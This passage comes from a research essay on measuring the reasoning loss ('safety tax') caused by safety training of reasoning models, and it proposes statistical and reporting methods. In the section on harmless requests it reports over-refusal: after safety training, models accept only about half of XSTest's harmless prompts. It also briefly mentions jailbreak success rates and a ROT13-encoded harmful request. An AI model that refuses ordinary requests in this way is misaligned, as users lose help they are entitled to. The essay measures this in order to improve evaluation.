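| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

On its own, R1 was less safe than V3, and jailbreaks worked on it most of the time. DeepSeek published no safety scores for Dev3, so we can't tell how much the final stage improved safety. R1 is therefore weak evidence that a developer can teach strong refusals without degrading reasoning. The small number of harmlessness prompts may explain why R1 kept its reasoning ability and why it resisted jailbreaks poorly.

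DeepSeek's own service relies on an external filter for much of its safety. The filter checks the user's message against a keyword list, then sends any flagged conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which evaluates it against written standards. The filter cannot damage R1's reasoning because it doesn't change R1's weights. But it makes the service withhold more responses, and it offers no protection when someone downloads the weights and runs the model without it.

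DeepSeek made the distilled models used in many safety tax experiments by SFT on the 800,000 examples from stage three. These models skipped R1's final stage, so they were never trained on the harmlessness reward. DeepSeek's paper lists plain Qwen2.5-32B as the starting point for the 32-billion-parameter version, as Jiang and colleagues did, so the chat model that Huang and colleagues used was the wrong baseline.

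### Teaching a model to reason about a safety policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other o-series models to think about a written safety policy before answering. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gave that model prompts on safety topics with the relevant part of the policy, so that the chains of thought would refer to the policy. A reward model with access to the same text filtered the responses. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and used the remaining examples for supervised fine-tuning.

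This step is a form of context distillation, with the safety policy as the prompt. After SFT, OpenAI used RL, again giving the reward model the policy when it scored responses.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how a porn site can take payments that the police can't trace. The request is written in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, compares the request with OpenAI's policy and decides to refuse. This refusal depends on reasoning, because a model that couldn't decode the message couldn't recognize the request as harmful.

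There are two reasons to expect a small safety tax from this method. The model wrote the training examples itself, and the examples contain full chains of thought, whereas refusals without any reasoning often did the most damage in the smaller experiments. But the model may be quite unlikely to cite a policy that is no longer in the prompt, so training could still have to change it a lot.

OpenAI's summary of the results does not settle this. It compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on safety tests, but gives no mathematics, science or coding scores from before and after the safety training. OpenAI had the model it needed for a before-and-after comparison, since it trained the helpful version first, and it had already published such a comparison of exam scores for GPT-4.

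OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more of the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT and refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest. DeepSeek also found o1 resistant to jailbreaks, with unsafe responses only 12.1% of the time. Its refusal results are less clear. o1 rejected 50.4% of DeepSeek's questions, about three times GPT-4o's rate, but DeepSeek wrote those questions to probe risky topics, so the rejections aren't over-refusal in the usual sense. DeepSeek suspected that a filter outside the model was responsible. On XSTest, which also contains harmful prompts, o1 scored 97.0% and GPT-4o 97.3% in independent results that DeepSeek cites.

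These comparisons also can't show how much of o1's safety came from deliberative alignment. o1 differs from GPT-4o in its reasoning training as well, and a test of the public service measures the model and any filters together.

### Why a good released model is weak evidence

R1 and o1 had similar scores on many reasoning tests, and o1 was much harder to jailbreak. This comparison doesn't show whether safety training weakened o1's reasoning, because a released model's scores are measured only after that training. A model that fell from 90% to 84% during safety training would still score higher than a rival at 80%.

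Comparing more released models doesn't solve this problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested 41 models from 12 developers on agent-safety benchmarks and found that models with similar MMLU and GPQA scores often differed in safety. Within a single developer's models, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for misaligned behaviour and +0.26 for jailbreak resistance. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in safety ranks on the first measure and 57% on the second.

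So developers evidently have a lot of influence over how safe a model is at a given level of capability. Safety training could still reduce reasoning a lot, a little or not at all. Suppose one developer starts with a model that scores 70% on reasoning, does a little safety training and loses 1 point. Another starts at 80%, does much more safety training and loses 6. The released models score 69% and 74%, so the safer model also reasons better, even though it lost more points. Developers with more money and better researchers may well do better on both safety and reasoning, which would hide the loss in this way.

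Scores from before and after a safety stage are much better evidence, but they still need a control when that stage includes reasoning data. By the definition in *SAVeR²*, R1's final stage had no tax on AIME, since accuracy rose. But if the same stage without harmlessness prompts would have reached 81% instead of 79.8%, safety training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, which the definition doesn't count.

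This control would have been cheap for R1. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours, not counting R1-Zero or the creation of the SFT data. At $2 an hour, that comes to $82,000. Repeating the last 400 steps without the harmlessness prompts and reward would have cost only part of that.

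## Measuring the loss beyond benchmark averages

Even in a well-controlled comparison, a drop in benchmark score after safety training might be due to chance, a token limit that cut responses short, a grader that couldn't parse the answers, or refusals to answer. Researchers can usually distinguish these causes from lost ability, but they need the individual responses as well as the averages.

### How large a drop chance can produce

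If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the chance error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors only about 5% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting each score's standard error beside it, but few safety tax papers do.

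The table applies the formulas to the s1.1-32B results that Huang and colleagues published, treating the scores as independent:

| Test | Questions | Before | After SafeChain | Drop in standard errors | After DirectRefusal | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 198 | 58.6 | 51.5 | 1.4 | 35.4 | 4.8 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 2.2 | 48.8 | 16.7 |

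After SafeChain, the model's AIME24 score fell by 10 points. This is the largest of the three SafeChain drops but the weakest evidence of a real loss, because it amounts to only 3 problems. It still accounts for almost half of the 7-point drop in the published average, which gives AIME24's 30 problems as much weight as MATH500's 500. That average fell by only 1.6 standard errors. If each problem is weighted equally, the model solved 38 fewer of the 728 problems, a drop of about 2.7 standard errors, so SafeChain probably did lower its scores. The drop after DirectRefusal is far too large to be due to chance.

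On small benchmarks, even these error bars are unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets every question wrong, the usual interval has zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. After DirectRefusal, s1.1 solved 4 AIME problems, which gives a usual interval of 1% to 25% and a Wilson interval of 5% to 30%.

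None of this accounts for differences between training runs. Repeating the safety training on the same data in a different random order would produce a somewhat different model. Huang and colleagues' runs were short enough that repeating them would have taken little compute.

### Gained and lost answers

Treating the scores as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and a comparison question by question cancels much of that variation. Miller gives the standard error for this paired comparison as

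$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_{before} - s_{after})}{n}}$$

where $s$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Only the questions on which the two models differ add to the noise.

Huang and colleagues did not publish results for individual questions, but their MATH500 totals would fit this invented example:

| | Correct after | Incorrect after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 430 | 28 | 458 |
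| Incorrect before | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Total | 437 | 63 | 500 |

The model lost 28 correct answers and gained 7, so the drop is still 21 problems, or 4.2 points. But the standard error falls from 1.9 points to 1.2, so the drop is now 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.2. If the two models' answers were independent, we would expect about 58 losses and 37 gains. That is implausible because the weaker model would have solved most of the problems the stronger one got wrong.

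Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Readers can therefore estimate the standard error of a difference even when a paper reports only averages. By this estimate, the MATH500 drop after SafeChain is roughly 3 standard errors.

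Paired comparison matters even more for papers that report no safety tax, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two precautions that would suit safety training. A null test compares two sets of samples from the same unchanged model to see how large a "change" noise can produce. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how small a change must be to count as negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that range. If the example above had 35 changed answers but no net loss, the 95% interval would still run from about −2.3 to +2.3 points, so it could not rule out a loss of 1 point.

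### Sampling each question more than once

Reasoning models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, which many safety tax papers use, ten times on AIME24. Its score averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The difference between two single runs of the unchanged model would therefore have a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is larger than the 6.7-point drop that Jiang and colleagues measured on AIME24 after training this model on SafeChain.

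Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used 50 runs on AIME 2025. Safety researchers have been slower to adopt repeated runs. For example, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared methods with one solution per problem on AIME24, MATH-500 and GPQA.

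Repeating questions can reduce the variance of a score only so far, because it doesn't add new questions. Miller considers a case where the chance of solving a question is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With $K$ answers per question, the variance is $(1 + 2/K)/3$ of its single-answer value, so four answers halve it, but no number of answers can reduce it below a third. Paired comparison reduces the variance that remains. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without either technique, but by only 2 to 4 points if both are used.

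Repeated answers to the same question are also not independent. In Miller's case, ten answers to each of 30 questions give a standard error of about 5.8 points, whereas treating them as answers to 300 separate questions would wrongly give 2.9. Software such as *evalci* (2026) accounts for the pairing and the repeated answers.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model nearly deterministic, but it is not a good substitute for repeated runs. It can change the average score, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) instead measures instability by rerunning each system in a fixed configuration.

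Taking more samples does not correct for questions the model has already seen. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation research, reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory but fail on benchmarks released after their training. A model could keep its score on memorized problems while its reasoning got worse, so at least one benchmark should be newer than the model.

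### Responses that run out of tokens

Long chains of thought take a lot of compute, so researchers often cap response length. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer scores zero. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* capped the thought and answer together at 5,000 tokens. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary chat model it was built on scored 57.4%. The benchmark has 12,032 questions, so the gap cannot be due to chance.

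Truncation is a likely cause. A reasoning model as accurate as the chat model would score 28.7% if it ran out of tokens on half the questions. Researchers could check this by counting the responses that reached 5,000 tokens and rerunning the test with a much higher cap.

Truncation doesn't explain all the odd scores. On MATH500, s1.1-7B scored 81.4% with the 5,000-token cap and 80.8% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test with a cap of 32,768, so the lower cap apparently didn't reduce its score. But the chat model scored only 19.2% in Xie and colleagues' test, compared with 77.1% in Hochlehnert and colleagues'. Chat models write fairly short solutions, so a poor prompt or a fault in extracting the answers is a better explanation than truncation.

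A cap on response length can distort the measured safety tax in either direction. Suppose safety training shortens the model's responses, so the share cut off falls from 50% to 20%, while accuracy on the finished responses falls from 57.4% to 45%. The benchmark score rises from 28.7% to 36%, and the model appears to have improved. If training makes responses longer instead, the score can fall with no loss of ability. Scoring only the finished responses doesn't solve the problem, because the unfinished ones tend to be answers to harder questions.

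Researchers should report the length of responses before and after training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even when the model had finished them, perhaps because hard problems take longer. Comparing lengths on the same questions controls for difficulty. If the typical solution shrinks from 4,000 tokens to 300, the model has probably stopped reasoning the way it did before training.

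### Finding the cause of each failure

Once the random noise is small enough, the responses themselves can show what went wrong:

| Cause | What to look for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The response stops at the token limit | Raise the limit |
| Answer format | The answer is right but the grader missed it | Regrade with a program that recognizes equivalent answers |
| Refusal | The model declines a harmless problem | Count refusals separately |
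| Skipped steps | The chain of thought is empty or very short | Start the response with the first step of a solution |
| Lost ability | The reasoning is complete but wrong | See whether the loss survives the other tests |

The original and safety-trained models need the same checks on every question. If researchers retest only the questions that the model got wrong after safety training but right before it, the model will answer some correctly by chance, and the loss will look more reversible than it is. Regrading only the safety-trained model creates a similar bias, because the grader also marked some of the original model's correct answers wrong.

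The two models should also run on the same software and hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on AIME24 in two evaluation programs, with the same settings and random seeds, and got 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Moving a model between computing clusters changed its AIME24 score by as much as 8 points. If the "before" score is copied from another paper, a difference in setup can therefore be mistaken for a loss from safety fine-tuning, or hide a real loss.

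Asking for a step-by-step solution is an easy retest, but Cai and colleagues' Qwen model often skipped the steps anyway. Supplying the opening line of a solution gets a model to write out the steps more reliably. Suppose the original model scores 90% normally and 91% with the opening line, while the safety-trained model scores 50% and 85%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 6, so 34 points of the loss came from how the model responded rather than what it could solve. The remaining 6 points are the better estimate of lost ability. Users still experience the full 40-point loss, because they don't supply an opening line.

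### What pass@k adds

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a model solved every problem before safety training and has a pass@1 of 50% afterward. If it solves each problem half the time, its pass@8 is 99.6%, so it has become less reliable but can still find the solutions. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the others, its pass@8 is 50%. That looks more like a loss of ability, but a model that refused the same problems every time, or always skipped the steps, would get the same score, so evaluators still need to read the responses.

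Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why the average alone can mislead. After RL on mathematics, their models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. On the Minerva benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent drop of this kind at 5 or 10 attempts. RL for safety might also raise the average while reducing the range of problems a model can solve, so it is worth checking for this effect.

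Lucky guesses inflate pass@$k$ more as $k$ grows. On GPQA, where each question has four options, guessing alone reaches a pass@16 of 99%, so the measure is useless there. Pass@$k$ works better for code, which has to pass a set of tests. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

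Pass@k is also noisy. When *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeated an eight-sample AIME24 test 16 times, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8. Pass@k also depends on sampling settings, so *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) advises interpreting it with caution. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a safety paper that does use the metric, found little change in pass@3 after training. To save computation, it tested only the first 100 problems of GSM8K and MATH-500, and all of AIME24.

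### Lost calibration at the same accuracy

A model can keep its accuracy and lose calibration, as GPT-4 did after RLHF. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model is 90% confident in all its answers and gets 40% right, its error is 0.5.

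Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the alignment tax should include loss of calibration. They compared pretrained models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.1%, but its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.45. The comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so it doesn't show how much safety training contributed.

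The damage seems at least partly reversible. Averaging the weights of the two versions recovered much of the calibration, and the result was often slightly more accurate than either. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used further fine-tuning to reduce the calibration error of preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%.

For reasoning models, the probability of the final answer token is a poor measure of confidence, because the chain of thought has usually determined the answer before the model generates that token. The share of repeated samples that agree on an answer is a reasonable alternative, and it needs no extra computation if researchers have already sampled each question ten times.

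### Tests with harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Xie and colleagues also tested s1.1-7B on the harmless prompts in XSTest. All figures are percentages:

| s1.1-7B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| After DirectRefusal | 99.5 | 49.8 |
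| After STAR-1 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| After R1-ACT | 98.4 | 81.2 |

The three datasets perform almost equally well in the middle column. In the last column, R1-ACT is far ahead, probably because its examples include harmless requests. After training on 10 R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, the model accepted only 43.8% of the harmless prompts.

A model that refuses everything scores 50 on a simple average of the two columns. The original model scores 69, DirectRefusal 75 and R1-ACT 90. On this measure, DirectRefusal improved the model's judgment only slightly and mostly made it refuse more.

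The problem also appears in models other than s1.1. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that over-refusal on XSTest in the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model rose from 1.6% to 36.4% after STAR-1 and to 41.2% after SAFEPATH.

Measured safety also depends on the choice of harmful prompts. After R1-ACT, s1.1-7B still gave harmful answers to 40.0% of the BeaverTails prompts, although it scored 98.4% on the other three safety tests.

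### Reasoning and safety at each checkpoint

Two methods are hard to compare by their final models alone if one model is safer and the other reasons better. Suppose method A ends with 90% safe responses and a reasoning score of 60%, while method B ends with 80% and 66%. If an earlier checkpoint of A had 80% safe responses and a reasoning score of 70%, A is the better method at that level of safety.

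Researchers can compare methods at the same level of safety by plotting reasoning scores against safety scores for checkpoints saved throughout training, which gives each method a curve. They should also plot over-refusal or set a maximum for it, because otherwise a method can score higher on safety just by refusing more.

Cai and colleagues described training the lowest-conflict heads as dominating the frontier between safety and general ability, which would require it to be at least as good as every alternative on both measures. In all three of their models, however, some alternative was safer. Llama, for example, reached 92.6% on safety and 61.3% on general ability with the lowest-conflict heads, and 94.4% and 57.8% with random heads. Cai and colleagues compared only finished models, and stopping the random-head run earlier might have produced the same balance as the lowest-conflict heads,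 or a worse one.

Xie and colleagues came close to having a curve, but they measured reasoning and safety after different numbers of DirectRefusal examples.

The last checkpoint may also be a poor choice even when only reasoning matters. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) followed models throughout SFT on reasoning tasks and found that performance on unfamiliar problems often rose first and then fell.

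### A minimum reporting protocol

A paper that claims to measure or remove the safety tax should report at least the following:

1. **Matched tests.** Run the original and safety-trained models with the same software, hardware, prompts and sampling settings. If the safety stage also includes reasoning data, add a control model trained without the safety examples.
2. **Repeated training.** Train at least three times with different random seeds and give the result of each run.
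3. **Separate subjects.** Give scores for mathematics, science and code as well as the average, which can hide a loss like the 6 points on LiveCodeBench in Sun and colleagues' SAVeR² experiment. Include a benchmark newer than the model.
4. **Repeated answers.** Sample each question at least ten times on benchmarks as small as AIME.
5. **Paired differences.** Publish the numbers of gained and lost answers and an interval for the change. A claim of no loss also needs a limit, chosen beforehand, on how large a negligible loss can be.
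6. **Length.** Allow about 32,000 tokens if the model supports it, and report typical response lengths and the share of responses that reached the limit.
7. **Types of failure.** Count refusals, unreadable answers and missing chains of thought on the reasoning benchmarks, then retest both models with the start of a solution supplied.
8. **Safety on the same checkpoints.** Report responses to plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests for every checkpoint with a reasoning score, including several from before the end of training.
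9. **Responses.** Release the full outputs and grading code, so that other researchers can check the causes of failure for themselves.
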